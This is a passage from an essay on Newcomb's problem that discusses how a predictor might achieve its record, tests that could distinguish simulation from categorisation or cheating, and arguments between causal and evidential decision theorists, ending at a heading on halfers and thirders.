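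Neal's claim is plausible at an accuracy of 0.9999, but much less plausible at the accuracies that most versions of the story support. In Aaronson's version, the predictor has played hundreds of games without a mistake, but 300 faultless games support an accuracy of only about 0.99. At that accuracy, the argument works only if more than one player in 50 is unpredictable by simpler means.

Even where simpler methods fail, the record may not show that the predictor runs a full simulation. In Soares's example, Omicron modelled only the rule a player used to settle a simple question about money. For players with a firm rule, such a model could be almost as accurate as a copy of the whole brain. So a very good record is better evidence of some modelling than of a simulation detailed enough to include broken pencils.

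### Is whatever predicts you another you?

Aaronson's post connects prediction to copying much more strongly. It begins with a definition: "'You' are anything that suffices to predict your future behavior." He writes that a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. If something else could predict your behaviour as well as you could, it would contain another copy of you.

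To show how much the predictor needs, Aaronson imagines a player whose mind wanders while he looks at the boxes. The player resents the predictor's arrogance, which reminds him of Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who once lectured him about hiding candy bars under his bed. He decides what to do by counting the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar". The total is 27, an odd number, and he thinks opening only one box would be odd, so he takes one box. To forecast this, the predictor would have to know about the camp, the counsellor and the candy, and that the player would think of them just then.

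The general argument resembles a reduction in computer science, which shows that solving one problem would be enough to solve another. Aaronson compares it to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will ever stop. Anyone who could solve that could also find out whether a program ever reaches a particular state, by altering the program so that it stops only when it gets there. Similarly, a player can make the choice of boxes depend on any fact about themselves, so a predictor that always gets the choice right must be able to get that fact right too.

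One reader objected that this assumes a predictor needs a complete emulation, when it only has to forecast which box the player will take, and emulating a small part of the brain might be enough for that. Aaronson answered that by "complete emulation" he meant anything that can predict the player's behaviour. Another reader thought it unreasonable to suppose that people can base the decision on any aspect of their experience, because their own computing power is limited. Aaronson replied that the predictor needs just enough power to forecast the choice and anything else the choice might depend on.

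That reply makes what the predictor must know depend on the player. The reduction shows that a predictor must know nearly everything about a person to be right about every way that person might make the choice. But a track record covers only the ways past players made it. If they all thought about money for ten minutes and then followed a familiar argument, a perfect record with them is no evidence that the predictor knows the name of anybody's camp counsellor. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) repeats the argument with the name of an obscure childhood friend, and the same reply applies.

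Aaronson's definition also includes too much. A being that saw the future directly could predict everything a person did without containing anything that thinks as the person does, yet the definition would count it as another copy of that person. Most people would want a copy of someone to work like them as well as predict them accurately. If the definition required that, it would assume that accurate predictors work like their subjects, and a player couldn't use it to show that they do.

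*Newcomb's Paradox*, an essay by researchers in constructor theory (a recent approach to fundamental physics), reaches a similar conclusion about perfect predictors by a different route. It argues that a person with free will creates new knowledge in order to choose. Nobody can have that knowledge before someone creates it, so the only way to predict the choice is to simulate an instance of the person, who creates it first. This is persuasive for a player who thinks of something new, but less so for one who follows an argument that thousands of others have already worked through, because the predictor could have learned from them which choice it leads to.

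### How physics might limit copying

The main difficulty for a simulator is getting the necessary information about a person's brain without destroying the brain, because the uncertainty principle and the no-cloning theorem limit how exactly anyone can measure and copy it. Computing power is a smaller problem. Aaronson notes that one agent needs only slightly more of it than another to calculate what the other will do.

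Aaronson considers it a large unsolved scientific question whether this matters for predicting people. He thinks it is easy to imagine worlds consistent with all known physics and biology in which quantum mechanics seriously limits an outsider's ability to scan, copy and predict brains, and others in which it doesn't. A predictor might try to avoid the problem by replacing every neuron with a microchip that does the same job and then copying the chips, but Aaronson asks how anyone would decide that a chip did the same job. Neal's rules for the examination would also rule out replacing the neurons.

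A physical limit on copying would weaken the inference from a perfect record to simulation. Suppose quantum physics limits the best possible simulator to an accuracy of 0.99 instead of 0.999. Its chance of getting through 1,000 games without a mistake falls from 37 per cent to about 0.004 per cent. In the four-way example, the probability of simulation after such a run would be only about four in a million, and nearly all the rest would go to cheating. A perfect record of 1,000 games would then be strong evidence against simulation.

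Aaronson argued in the comments on his post that quantum uncertainty wouldn't remove the paradox, because the predictor only needs the probabilities of the player's choices, as in his version for players who randomise. The puzzle about what to choose would remain, but such a predictor may not have a near-perfect record. Neal points out that its accuracy can be as low as one half.

### Modelling with an ordinary record

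An unremarkable record doesn't rule out modelling, because someone like Neal's careless assistant may have reversed some of the results of an excellent simulation. If the simulation is right with probability s and the assistant reverses a share m of its results, the predictor's accuracy is s(1 − m) + (1 − s)m. With s = 0.999 and m = 0.3, this is just under 0.70. Some of Neal's category predictors reach that accuracy with two or three groups.

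Methods with the same hit rate will make their mistakes on different people. In the 2006 paper, Neal observes that the assistant's errors have nothing to do with what kind of person the player is, so no player has a reason to think that they in particular can beat the game. But a faulty simulation might fail whenever a player thinks of a certain argument, and a player who had just thought of it would have a reason to think they could beat the game. A category predictor would make most of its mistakes on people who differ from the rest of their group. A record that lists who the players were and how they chose is therefore much more informative than a percentage.

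Research on much simpler choices also suggests that a predictor with access to the brain isn't always more accurate than one without it. Aaronson describes a study in which Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict, four or more seconds ahead, which of two buttons a person would press. They were right about 60 per cent of the time. Years earlier, Aaronson had written a program that predicted the next letter as people typed G and H in any order. It based each prediction only on which letter had usually followed the same short sequence before, and was right about 70 per cent of the time. The tasks were different, so the two results can't be fairly compared. Aaronson suggests a fair test that would compare brain scans with a carefully designed learning program that is given only the person's earlier button presses.

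A similar comparison would help in Newcomb's problem. If a predictor claims to scan brains, we should compare its accuracy with that of the best forecast based on the player's age, opinions and past choices. An accuracy of 0.95 is impressive if that forecast achieves 0.6, but not very impressive if it achieves 0.94.

### Evidence that would tell the methods apart

Results in ordinary games can't show whether a predictor is a simulator or an equally accurate category predictor, but results in unusual games could. The table gives the results to expect from three kinds of predictor, each with an excellent record in ordinary games.

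| What the player does | Category predictor | Simulator | Cheat with a trapdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a new argument after the forecast | Often wrong | Nearly always right, if it knew what the player would read | Always right |
| Chooses by an obscure mental calculation | Right about half the time | Nearly always right | Always right |
| Goes against their own group | Usually wrong | Nearly always right | Always right |
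| Chooses by a quantum measurement | Right about half the time | Right about half the time | Always right |

An experimenter could leave a sealed page containing an argument that nobody has seen before in the room where the player deliberates. The predictor would be allowed to read the page before forecasting, because otherwise even a perfect simulation of the player would lack information the player is about to learn. A simulator can include the page in the simulated room, but a category predictor has no record of how people respond to it. The experimenter would have to write a new argument for each game to keep the category predictor from building up such a record.

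Suppose such arguments change the choices of 30 per cent of players, and a category predictor with an ordinary accuracy of 0.999 can't tell which players. Its accuracy in these games is then about 0.70. Twenty correct predictions in a row in these games would favour the simulator over the category predictor by more than 1,200 to 1, while 20 in ordinary games wouldn't favour either.

Basing the choice on an obscure calculation makes an even sharper test. Neal's example is a player who takes one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number, which few people know until they work it out. The player should pick the calculation after the examination, and an experimenter would need some way to confirm that they followed it. A predictor that can only guess has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. Such a run would show that the predictor represented this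 part of the player's reasoning, but perhaps no more than that, because a predictor that foresaw the use of the phone number could look it up and do the sum. A choice that depended on Aaronson's camp counsellor would be a harder test, because the predictor couldn't look him up in a directory.

An investigator might not need a new experiment to test the predictor on players who go against their group. If the record from the town of Norwegians and Italians shows that the predictor foresaw the first Norwegian to take both boxes, the predictor must have used something besides nationality, though it could still be a narrower category, such as Norwegians who have read Nozick. Each correct prediction of an exception rules out the groupings the investigator has thought of, but not the other alternatives to modelling.

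None of these tests would catch the trapdoor, since it works however the player decides. A quantum measurement would. *Newcomb's Paradox* argues that no perfect predictor is possible for an agent that lets such a measurement determine its choice, because one would violate the laws of quantum mechanics. If the player makes the two outcomes equally likely, an honest predictor that tries to name the choice will be right about half the time, whatever its method. Twenty successes in a row would be very strong evidence of cheating, or of something stranger. (An ordinary coin might not be enough, since Neal thinks that a sufficiently detailed simulation of the room might include the fall of the coin.)

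Sealed forecasts would help too. Aaronson suggests that a predictor could put its forecast in an envelope for the subject to open after choosing, or publish a cryptographic commitment, a coded message that it can't alter later, and release the key once the subject has chosen. If the sealed forecast was "one box" but a two-boxer found the opaque box empty, somebody must have tampered with the box or wrongly left it empty. The organisers could guard against accomplices by drawing the subjects by lot from a large population.

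Inspecting the mechanism would be more direct than any of this. An engineer could check whether the predictor takes detailed measurements of each player, and whether its calculation has parts that correspond to steps in the player's deliberation. The engineer could also remove inputs and see how the forecasts change. If the predictor does just as well without its brain scans, it probably wasn't using them to follow anyone's reasoning. If altering one step in a simulated deliberation changes the forecast as a real change of mind would change the player's choice, the case for modelling is strong, even if the predictor has played only a few games.

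## Whether the boxes are fixed independently of the choice

An engineer who had inspected the mechanism could tell the player how the forecast came about. Two-boxers would usually answer that this makes no difference, because the boxes are already fixed. They could mean any of three things:

- **Earlier in time:** something settled the contents before the player chose.
- **Causal independence:** the choice has no influence on the contents.
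- **Evidential independence:** the choice gives no information about the contents.

Let M be the event that the million is in the opaque box. The second and third claims are then:

Causal independence: Pr(M | do(one-box)) = Pr(M | do(two-box))

Evidential independence: Pr(M | one-box) = Pr(M | two-box)

The word "do" marks a choice imposed by something outside the player's deliberation. An experimenter could estimate the probabilities in the first formula by letting the predictor fill the boxes as usual and then drawing lots to decide which players take one box. For the second formula, the experimenter would let the players choose for themselves.

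A common cause can make the first equation true and the second false:

```
earlier state of the player ---> forecast ---> contents of the opaque box
            |
            +---> choice
```

In the earlier example, half the players lean toward one-boxing and half toward two-boxing, 90 per cent of players choose as they lean, and the predictor bases its forecast on the leaning. Suppose that players can't feel which way they lean. When they choose for themselves, 90 per cent of one-boxers and 10 per cent of two-boxers find the million. When they draw lots instead, half of each group finds it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses a similar diagram and describes CDT as cutting the arrow that leads into the choice, which is also the effect of drawing lots.

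The order of events matters less than it seems. In Nozick's variant where the money goes in after the choice, the amount depends on an earlier forecast, so the choice still has no influence on the contents. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, also calls the order inessential and says that putting the forecast first only makes the lack of influence more vivid. Past events also need not be evidentially independent of present acts. For example, a neighbour hanging up a wet coat is evidence that it has been raining.

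### Do the two arguments assume different probabilities?

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. Benford had worked with Newcomb, who said he would take only the opaque box because there was no point in fighting a godlike being. The paper calls the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. With y for the choice and g for the forecast, their assumptions are:

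Fearful: P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

Realist: P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g)

In Fearful's game, the predictor's skill fixes the probability of each forecast given each choice, and the player controls only P(y). If the predictor is accurate enough, the player does best by making one-boxing certain. In Realist's game, the predictor controls P(g) and the player's choice of P(y) doesn't affect it, so the player does best by making two-boxing certain.

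The two kinds of control conflict with each other. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about each choice, and the player takes one box with probability 0.75. The predictor then forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.7. The player takes one box with a probability of about 0.96 when that is the forecast, and 0.25 when the forecast is two-boxing. For Realist these two probabilities would have to be equal, which is possible only if the player is certain to choose one way or the predictor is no better than chance. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the usual statement of the problem leaves open which game the player is in. They add that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant, since the conflict arises at almost any level of accuracy.

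Neal objects that Realist's structure leaves out the defining feature of the problem, the predictor's having some skill. If the choice and the forecast were probabilistically independent, the predictor would do no better than a coin flip. But two-boxers don't have to assume independence. They can accept that choices and forecasts are correlated and still weight the payoffs by the overall probability of each forecast, as David Lewis insisted in 1981. In the example with hidden leanings, EDT uses a probability of 0.9 for the million if you one-box and 0.1 if you two-box, while CDT uses 0.5 for both acts, and all three numbers come from the same joint distribution.

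Neal's objection seems right about Nozick's problem. Wolpert and Benford wanted a solution that didn't rely on causality, which they consider a controversial concept, and they used only two variables. With two variables, either the forecast depends on the choice, the choice depends on the forecast, or they are unrelated. Once the player's earlier state is added as a third variable, the forecast and the choice can be correlated without either one causing the other. But their calculation also shows that a player who could choose with the same probabilities whatever their earlier state would be impossible to predict from that state, which two-boxers tend to overlook. So anyone the predictor can forecast isn't independent of the past in Realist's sense.

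### Decisions that begin before the forecast

Spohn was, in his own words, "an ardent two-boxer" from 1976. He still accepts CDT but now thinks it recommends taking one box. His argument separates the decision, a state of mind that includes the player's beliefs, desires and intention, from the later act of picking up the boxes.

In Ellery Eells's causal picture, an unknown earlier factor influences both the forecast and the decision, and the decision causes the act. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains that Eells thought simple versions of EDT wrongly treat this common cause as a dependence of the box's contents on the act. Players who know what they have decided learn nothing more about the box from carrying out the decision, so they should take both. Spohn changes this picture by removing the unknown factor and letting the decision itself cause both the forecast and the act.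 A decision to take one box then helps to put the million in the box, by ordinary causation that runs forward in time, so CDT recommends making that decision.

Spohn finds the idea easier to see in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you later drink. By noon you would have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't form the intention. Spohn answers that being decided by midnight includes refusing to reconsider. Someone who is decided in this sense gets the $10,000 and drinks the toxin at noon.

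Spohn also changes the smoking story. He would smoke in the standard version, but in his version the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoking. He thinks a rational person then wouldn't have the desire, and so wouldn't smoke.

Newcomb's player may first hear of the boxes after the predictor has filled them, so Spohn needs the decision to exist already as a latent view. He compares it to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold without ever having considered the question. He concedes that this "may be the weak part" of his account.

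Viger and colleagues try to repair it by treating a decision as a process that starts at the interview with the predictor and ends when the player takes the boxes. They compare it to a golf swing. The follow-through happens after the ball has left the club, so it can't affect the ball's flight. But an injured golfer who plans to stop swinging at impact, to spare her shoulder, will keep hitting bad shots, because planning to stop changes how she swings before impact. They argue that a rational player's thoughts at the interview and at the boxes are likewise parts of one process, and that only someone who will follow through on one-boxing will look like a one-boxer to the predictor. They agree that a friend who takes the player's place after the interview should take both boxes, since the prediction wasn't about the friend.

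Defenders of CDT can accept much of this, including that a player who has yet to meet the predictor has good reason to become a committed one-boxer. The golfer's shots go wrong because her plan to ease off changes the swing before the club reaches the ball. If she had swung normally and a sudden pain had stopped her just after impact, the shot would have been unaffected. Neal's reply to Spohn applies the same reasoning to the boxes, because players have time to reconsider after the predictor has filled them. Spohn's advice is sound for a decision that the predictor detects. For a player making up their mind in front of the boxes, his diagram and that of Viger and colleagues describe an earlier stage.

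The one-boxer's best answer is that the predictor nearly always foresees changes of mind too. That is true of a good predictor, but it only means that switching to two-boxing is evidence that the box is empty, not that the switch affects what the box holds.

### What would have been in the box

Two-boxers often argue that a one-boxer who has just won the million would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes. Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, rejects this conditional in favour of a backtracking one, in which the past changes to fit the different choice. If she had taken both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and the opaque box would have been empty. Likewise, a two-boxer can say, "If I had one-boxed, the opaque box would have been full."

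Philosophers commonly judge such conditionals by what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the "if" clause is true. Lewis's standard method keeps the past as it was until just before the choice, when a "miracle", a small local violation of the laws of nature, makes the player choose differently, so the money stays where it was. Horgan thinks people can also rank worlds by giving more weight to the predictor's being right than to keeping the past the same.

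Following Horgan, Viger and colleagues pose a dilemma for Lewis's method. If the tiny miracle doesn't affect the predictor, the forecast is wrong, which contradicts the stipulated success rate. If it does affect the predictor, the box is empty. The first half of the dilemma is weak when the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, because one imagined mistake is compatible with that rate. It is much stronger when the predictor can't be wrong, since nobody could then get $1,001,000.

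CDT's defenders reply that both kinds of conditional are legitimate, but that only the kind with a fixed past matters for deciding what to do. The miracle is an awkward part of this reply, and Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* proposes removing it by holding fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice. On this account, if the player had chosen differently, the laws would still have held and the universe would have begun in the same way. John Martin Fischer went further and claimed that two-boxers could accept the backtracking conditionals and still rely on dominance. *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* (Carlson 1998) argues that he was wrong. Fischer replied in 2001 that a free choice has to start from the past as it actually was.

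Michael Dummett thought the dispute about conditionals was beside the point. He granted that, after taking one box, he might be entitled to say that he would have got more by taking both, but he regarded this as a fact about how people use such sentences. Before choosing, he argued, he would be a fool to ignore how probable it is that taking both will get him only $1,000. *Two-boxing is irrational* makes a similar objection. Someone who has decided to take both boxes expects to get $1,000, and can justify the decision only by the aim of getting more than they would have got from one box. The paper denies that this aim is intelligible.

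That seems too harsh. A patient who takes a painkiller may expect to be in pain all evening and aim only to be in less pain than they would be without it. The real disagreement between the two sides is about which sense of "would" a sensible aim should use, and studying the grammar of conditionals is unlikely to resolve it.

### Price's evidential view of causation

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, proposes to end the dispute by changing the account of causation. He starts from Lewis's view that someone who knows a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads should believe to degree 0.5 that it will. Lewis allowed an exception for people with direct evidence of the outcome, such as from a reliable crystal ball, who may follow that evidence instead.

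Price argues that this exception conflicts with Lewis's two-boxing. Suppose a bet on heads wins $50 if the coin lands heads and loses $100 if it lands tails. Judged by the chances, the bet is worth −$25. But a seer with a perfect record tells the gambler that the coin will land heads if they bet and tails if they don't. A gambler who trusts the seer will bet, even though betting has no ordinary influence on the coin. This is how an evidential decision theorist would reason. Price thinks Newcomb's problem is the same kind of case, in which the unusual evidence depends on what the player does.

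The philosopher Ned Hall had suggested that crystal balls show that the chances themselves are odd. If the ball reliably shows heads, the chance of heads was never 50 per cent. Price makes a similar claim about causation. On his view, part of what causation means is that beliefs about causes guide what an agent expects given each act. If a player ought to expect the million after one-boxing and not after two-boxing, then the choice makes a strange kind of causal difference, and EDT and CDT lead to the same choice.

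Price anticipates the obvious reply from defenders of CDT, that he has only changed what "cause" means. The smoking lesion case gives the reply some force, because smoking is evidence of cancer in that case, but nobody wants to say that it causes cancer. Price doesn't say so either. He sides with one-boxers in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem and with two-boxers in the more realistic ones, and offers a criterion for telling the two kinds of case apart.

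A category predictor presumably belongs with the realistic cases. If an experimenter drew lots to decide who took one box, the predictor's forecasts would stop matching the choices, and CDT's defenders would take that as good evidence that a common cause alone had explained the earlier matches. Price's proposal is most useful if one-boxers still get the million when lots decide, nobody has cheated and nothing could have foreseen the draw. Many causal decision theorists might then also begin to wonder whether the choice influenced what was in the boxes.

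### Pollock's gene test

If an ordinary common cause explains the predictor's success, a player might be able to find out which form of that cause they have. John Pollock thought knowing this would settle what to do. His *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010) argues that the standard arguments are incomplete until one asks how the predictor makes its predictions, and that the answer supports a form of CDT.

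In Pollock's story, which Neal recounts, the predictor looks at a gene with two variants. It puts the million in the box for carriers of the "one box" variant and leaves it empty for carriers of the "two box" variant. A genetic test will tell players which variant they have, free in one version of the story and for $500 in another. The argument goes:

1. A player who learns that they have the "one box" variant knows that the million is there, and should take both boxes.
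2. A player who learns that they have the "two box" variant knows that the box is empty, and should take both boxes.
3. Every player has one variant or the other.
4. So a player who doesn't know which they have should also take both boxes, and shouldn't pay $500 to find out.

Arif Ahmed accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. Before the test, taking one box is evidence that the million is there, but after the test the player already knows whether it is, so the choice is no longer evidence of anything. He concludes that the player faces two different problems and can rationally choose differently in them. He says that assuming the loss of this evidence makes no difference would "beg the question against EDT".

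The step from 3 to 4 relies on the sure-thing principle: if you would prefer one act whichever way things are, you should prefer it when you don't know how they are. Everyone agrees that the principle needs a restriction. A student might prefer not to revise if she is going to pass, and also if she is going to fail, but it doesn't follow that she shouldn't revise, because revising affects whether she passes. The principle is reliable only when the act and the circumstances are independent. Pollock's argument succeeds if causal independence is enough and fails if the principle also requires evidential independence. So the gene test makes the disagreement very clear, but it gives someone who already one-boxes for Ahmed's reasons no new reason to change.

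It does show what the one-boxer is committed to. Suppose that half of all players have each variant and that 90 per cent of carriers choose as their variant suggests. Under EDT, the value of the $500 test depends on whether asking for it is a sign of which variant the player has.

| What the player does | Asking for the test is no sign of the variant | Asking is as good a sign as one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
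| Takes one box untested | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Takes both boxes untested | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| Pays for the test, then takes both | $500,500 | $900,500 |

In the first case EDT recommends refusing the test even if it is free, since taking a free test would be worth $501,000 and one-boxing without it $900,000. In the second it recommends paying $500 for a result that won't change what the player does next. CDT recommends neither, because an untested two-boxer gets as much from the boxes as a tested one and keeps the $500. Neal thinks paying is clearly irrational. He adds that very few players could be offered the test, and only by luck after the forecast, because otherwise their choices would spoil the predictor's data.

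Pollock first supposed that the gene merely inclines people who haven't fully solved the problem, so that rational, informed players would take both boxes whichever variant they had and receive $501,000 on average. Neal points out that such players wouldn't expect to find the million-dollar box empty when they take both, so for them it isn't a Newcomb problem. Pollock later considered a more complex property that predicts even careful deliberation, but said that the player's choice would then not really be voluntary. Neal finds this strange, because if the property removes the player's freedom, it does so whether or not a predictor uses it.

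### A lesion that affects the decision rule

A closer parallel to Newcomb's problem would be a common cause that acts on how people reason. Neal intends his lesion to be such a cause. It inclines people toward a decision rule such as CDT instead of giving them a craving. To make this less fanciful, he imagines a history in which people wrongly believed that smoking and cancer were correlated for some reason other than smoking causing cancer. Everyone wanted to smoke, but some refrained because of the supposed correlation. Researchers later found a real correlation. A trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain found no difference in cancer rates, and interviews found no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and non-smokers. The remaining explanation is that something affects both cancer and people's decision rules.

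Since no craving has already given people evidence that they are likely to get cancer, EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks they should still smoke, and gives a more everyday comparison. Suppose you notice that people who make sensible decisions get cancer more often than people who make foolish ones, perhaps because some gene affects both. You would hardly make a foolish decision to protect yourself, and it is doubtful that you could make it for that reason and still regard it as foolish.

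Neal also considers a version of "Why ain'cha rich?", the one-boxers' taunt to two-boxers, in which a healthy non-smoker asks a dying smoker why he is dying if he is so smart. The smoker can answer that he had the lesion through no fault of his own, just as he could if the lesion had worked through a craving. His usual retort, that the non-smoker could have done better by smoking, is less convincing. People without the lesion rarely reason in a way that leads them to smoke, so Neal allows that they could have done better only with unusual effort.

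Neal asks how a defender of EDT who abstains in this case could justify smoking in the standard one. They can appeal to the tickle defence, which applies to the standard case but not to Neal's, where only the decision reveals the lesion. Neal suspects that this defence is a rationalisation, and that nearly everyone smokes in the standard case because they can see that smoking does no harm. He may well be right about why people find the standard case easy. But a defender of EDT can consistently treat the two cases differently, and the standard case will not settle Neal's for anyone who is less sure about his.

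### The same forecast for everyone

In Neal's other intermediate case, the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population instead of predicting each person's choice. It estimates q, the proportion of people who would take one box, and puts the million in everybody's opaque box if q is above one half. Otherwise it leaves all the opaque boxes empty. Players learn that q is either R or 1 − R, for instance 0.8 or 0.2, but not which.

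A player who considers the two values equally likely and regards themselves as typical can treat their own choice as a sample of one. After they choose one box, the probability that most people do the same, and so that the million is there, is

0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R

The same calculation gives a probability of R that the box is empty given that the player chooses both. With R = 0.8, EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, as it would with an individual predictor that was right 80 per cent of the time. CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

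Within any one population, however, two-boxers leave $1,000 richer than one-boxers, because everyone's opaque box has the same contents. Neal concludes that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument has no force here. One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor, but only because each takes their own choice as a sign of what the majority chooses.

A defender of EDT might count differently. Suppose the predictor plays in two towns of 1,000 people each, one where 80 per cent take one box and one where 20 per cent do.

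| | One-boxers | Each receives | Two-boxers | Each receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 800 | $1,000,000 | 200 | $1,001,000 |
| Second town | 200 | $0 | 800 | $1,000 |
| Both towns, on average | 1,000 | $800,000 | 1,000 | $201,000 |

Across both towns, one-boxers are on average almost $600,000 richer than two-boxers, although two-boxers are richer within each town. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The one-boxers' whole advantage arises because most of them live in the first town, and choosing one box doesn't move anybody there, although a player who doesn't know which town they are in could argue that the bottom row is the relevant one. A track record that listed only choices and winnings would look just like that of a predictor with an accuracy of 0.8 for each choice.

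Real players couldn't say why their choices tend to match those of their neighbours. Neal imagines the game in Toronto and suggests that the cause could be the climate, shared genes, or a book that many people bought at the same shop. He thinks that players can't list every possible cause, but that those who follow CDT don't need to, because taking two boxes is better whichever is correct. He suspects that some people one-box because this uncertainty encourages what Shafir and Tversky called quasi-magical thinking, in which people who are uncertain make a choice they wouldn't make if they knew the answer, whatever it was. Ahmed's objection to Pollock applies here too, since Neal, like Pollock, reasons from what is best in each case to what is best when the case is unknown.

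The impersonal problem is still a good guide to category predictors, because a predictor that makes one forecast for each group in effect sets a separate impersonal problem for each. In the earlier example with a large group and a small one, one-boxers got far more on average under the majority rule, but within each group two-boxers got $1,000 more. The one-boxers' average was higher because most of them belonged to the small group, where every opaque box was full.

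The comparison gets harder to make as the groups get narrower. If a predictor copies each player's reasoning exactly, everyone in a group reasons identically and so chooses identically. A one-boxer's group then contains no two-boxer whose winnings could show that the one-boxer could have had another $1,000.

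## Choosing when you might be the predictor's simulation

A predictor that copies a player's reasoning in enough detail may create a second person who does the same reasoning. That person would have the player's memories and would seem to themselves to be standing in front of two boxes, trying to decide what to take. The predictor would then fill the real boxes according to what the simulated player chooses. A player who can't tell which of the two they are can't be sure that the predictor has filled the boxes yet. CDT's argument for two-boxing depends on the choice having no effect on what is in the opaque box, but a simulated player's choice does affect it, by ordinary causation that runs forward in time.

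### How the idea developed

Neal wrote a paper on this idea in about 1986, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. Aaronson thought of it independently around 2002 and published it on his blog in November 2005, believing nobody had discussed it in the literature. A blogger called Count Iblis posted a version a month later.

In his post, Aaronson argues that a reliable predictor must contain a copy of the player, and asks how the player could know that they aren't the copy. Pinching yourself proves nothing, because the copy does the same and draws the same conclusion. If you lead "a double life inside the Predictor's head", your decision can put the million in the box without influencing the past. In his 2013 essay, Aaronson describes the player and the simulation as two entities, separated in space and time, that are "tethered together" and share interests. He calls this the only justification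 for one-boxing that makes sense to him.

Neal (2006) writes that he would find the case for two-boxing convincing if nobody had to explain how the predictor became so accurate. He also reconsiders Nozick's helper, who can see into the opaque box and hopes the player will take both. If the player is the simulation, the helper may not exist. Neal argues that a helper who exists and understands the situation will advise taking one box. That seems right only if the helper is as unsure of being real as the player is, since a helper who was certain of being real would still want the player to have the extra $1,000.

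The 2026 paper contains the full calculation. Neal finds it strange that earlier writers described predictors that simulate the player but didn't notice that the player might be the simulation. His example is Lewis, who proposed an atom-for-atom replica in 1979.

### What CDT recommends

Suppose you know that the predictor runs one simulation of you, but you have no evidence about whether you are the simulation or the real player. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half. He also assumes that you want the real player to get as much money as possible, whichever you are.

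| Who you are | What your choice causes | What the real player gains if you take one box instead of two |
|---|---|---|
| The real player | Which boxes the real player takes | −$1,000 |
| The simulation | Whether the predictor fills the opaque box | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is better if you are real and one-boxing is better if you are simulated, so neither act dominates. CDT has to weigh the two effects by their probabilities:

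½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

One-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing, so CDT recommends it. The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the calculation. If you are the simulation, one-boxing adds $1,000,000 to the real player's winnings, whether the real player takes one box or two. If you are real, one-boxing costs you $1,000, whether the opaque box is full or empty.

The $499,500 figure is about half of what a one-boxer might expect, because it covers only one of two decisions. If the real and simulated players both take one box, the real player leaves with $1,000,000, and if both take two, with $1,000. The difference is $999,000, which is twice the figure. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $999,000 × R more than two-boxing, because your choice also counts as evidence of what the other player chooses. The two theories give the same figure when R is one half, and EDT's is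 larger for any better predictor.

Since EDT and CDT both recommend one-boxing here, this version of the problem can't show which theory is right. Neal uses this to answer an argument for EDT. One-boxing is most appealing when the predictor is almost never wrong, and he thinks only a simulator could be that accurate. If so, the appeal of one-boxing doesn't support EDT over CDT, since both recommend it. His argument is less successful as an explanation of why people one-box, because many would presumably do so for an oracle whose methods they had never thought about.

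A mathematics student reached the same result independently in a forum post, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*. One reader objected that a theory on which a choice affects an earlier prediction is no longer CDT. The student replied by setting out the order of events:

1. The predictor scans the player and starts the simulation.
2. The simulated player chooses.
3. The predictor fills the real boxes according to that choice.
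4. The real player chooses.

The simulated choice, not the real one, influences what is in the boxes, so no effect comes before its cause. Unusually, the person choosing doesn't know whether they are at step 2 or step 4. Another commenter compared this to knowing from family stories that you are descended from someone famous, but not whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. CDT can handle this uncertainty in the usual way, by assigning probabilities.

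### How likely the simulation has to be

Neal considers only players who know that the predictor simulates them, and sets aside those who merely suspect it. The same arithmetic covers them too. Let s be the probability that you are the simulation, and suppose that a real player's choice has no influence on the box. One-boxing is then worth

$1,000,000s − $1,000(1 − s)

more than two-boxing under CDT. This is positive when s is greater than 1/1001, or just under 0.1 per cent.

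A player is more likely to have a view about c, the probability that the predictor simulates them at all, than about s. There are two common ways to calculate s from c. One gives s = c/2, which requires c to be above about 0.2 per cent, and the other gives s = c/(1 + c), which requires c to be above 0.1 per cent.

| Money in the open box | s must exceed | c must exceed, if s = c/2 | c must exceed, if s = c/(1 + c) |
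|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.0999% | 0.1998% | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | 9.1% | 18.2% | 10% |

With Nozick's amounts, CDT recommends two boxes only to players who are almost certain that nobody is simulating them. In the earlier example with four explanations of the record, the probability of simulation after 100 faultless games was 6.9 per cent, far above both thresholds. If the open box held $100,000, that probability would be too low for CDT to recommend one box.

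A player in one of Neal's realistic experiments could reasonably be that certain, because present technology is nowhere near able to simulate a person's thoughts. A player facing a superintelligence or an alien would find it harder to be so confident. A causal decision theorist who thinks there is even a 1% chance that such a being uses simulation should take one box, unless they reject one of the argument's other premises.

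### Halfers and thirders

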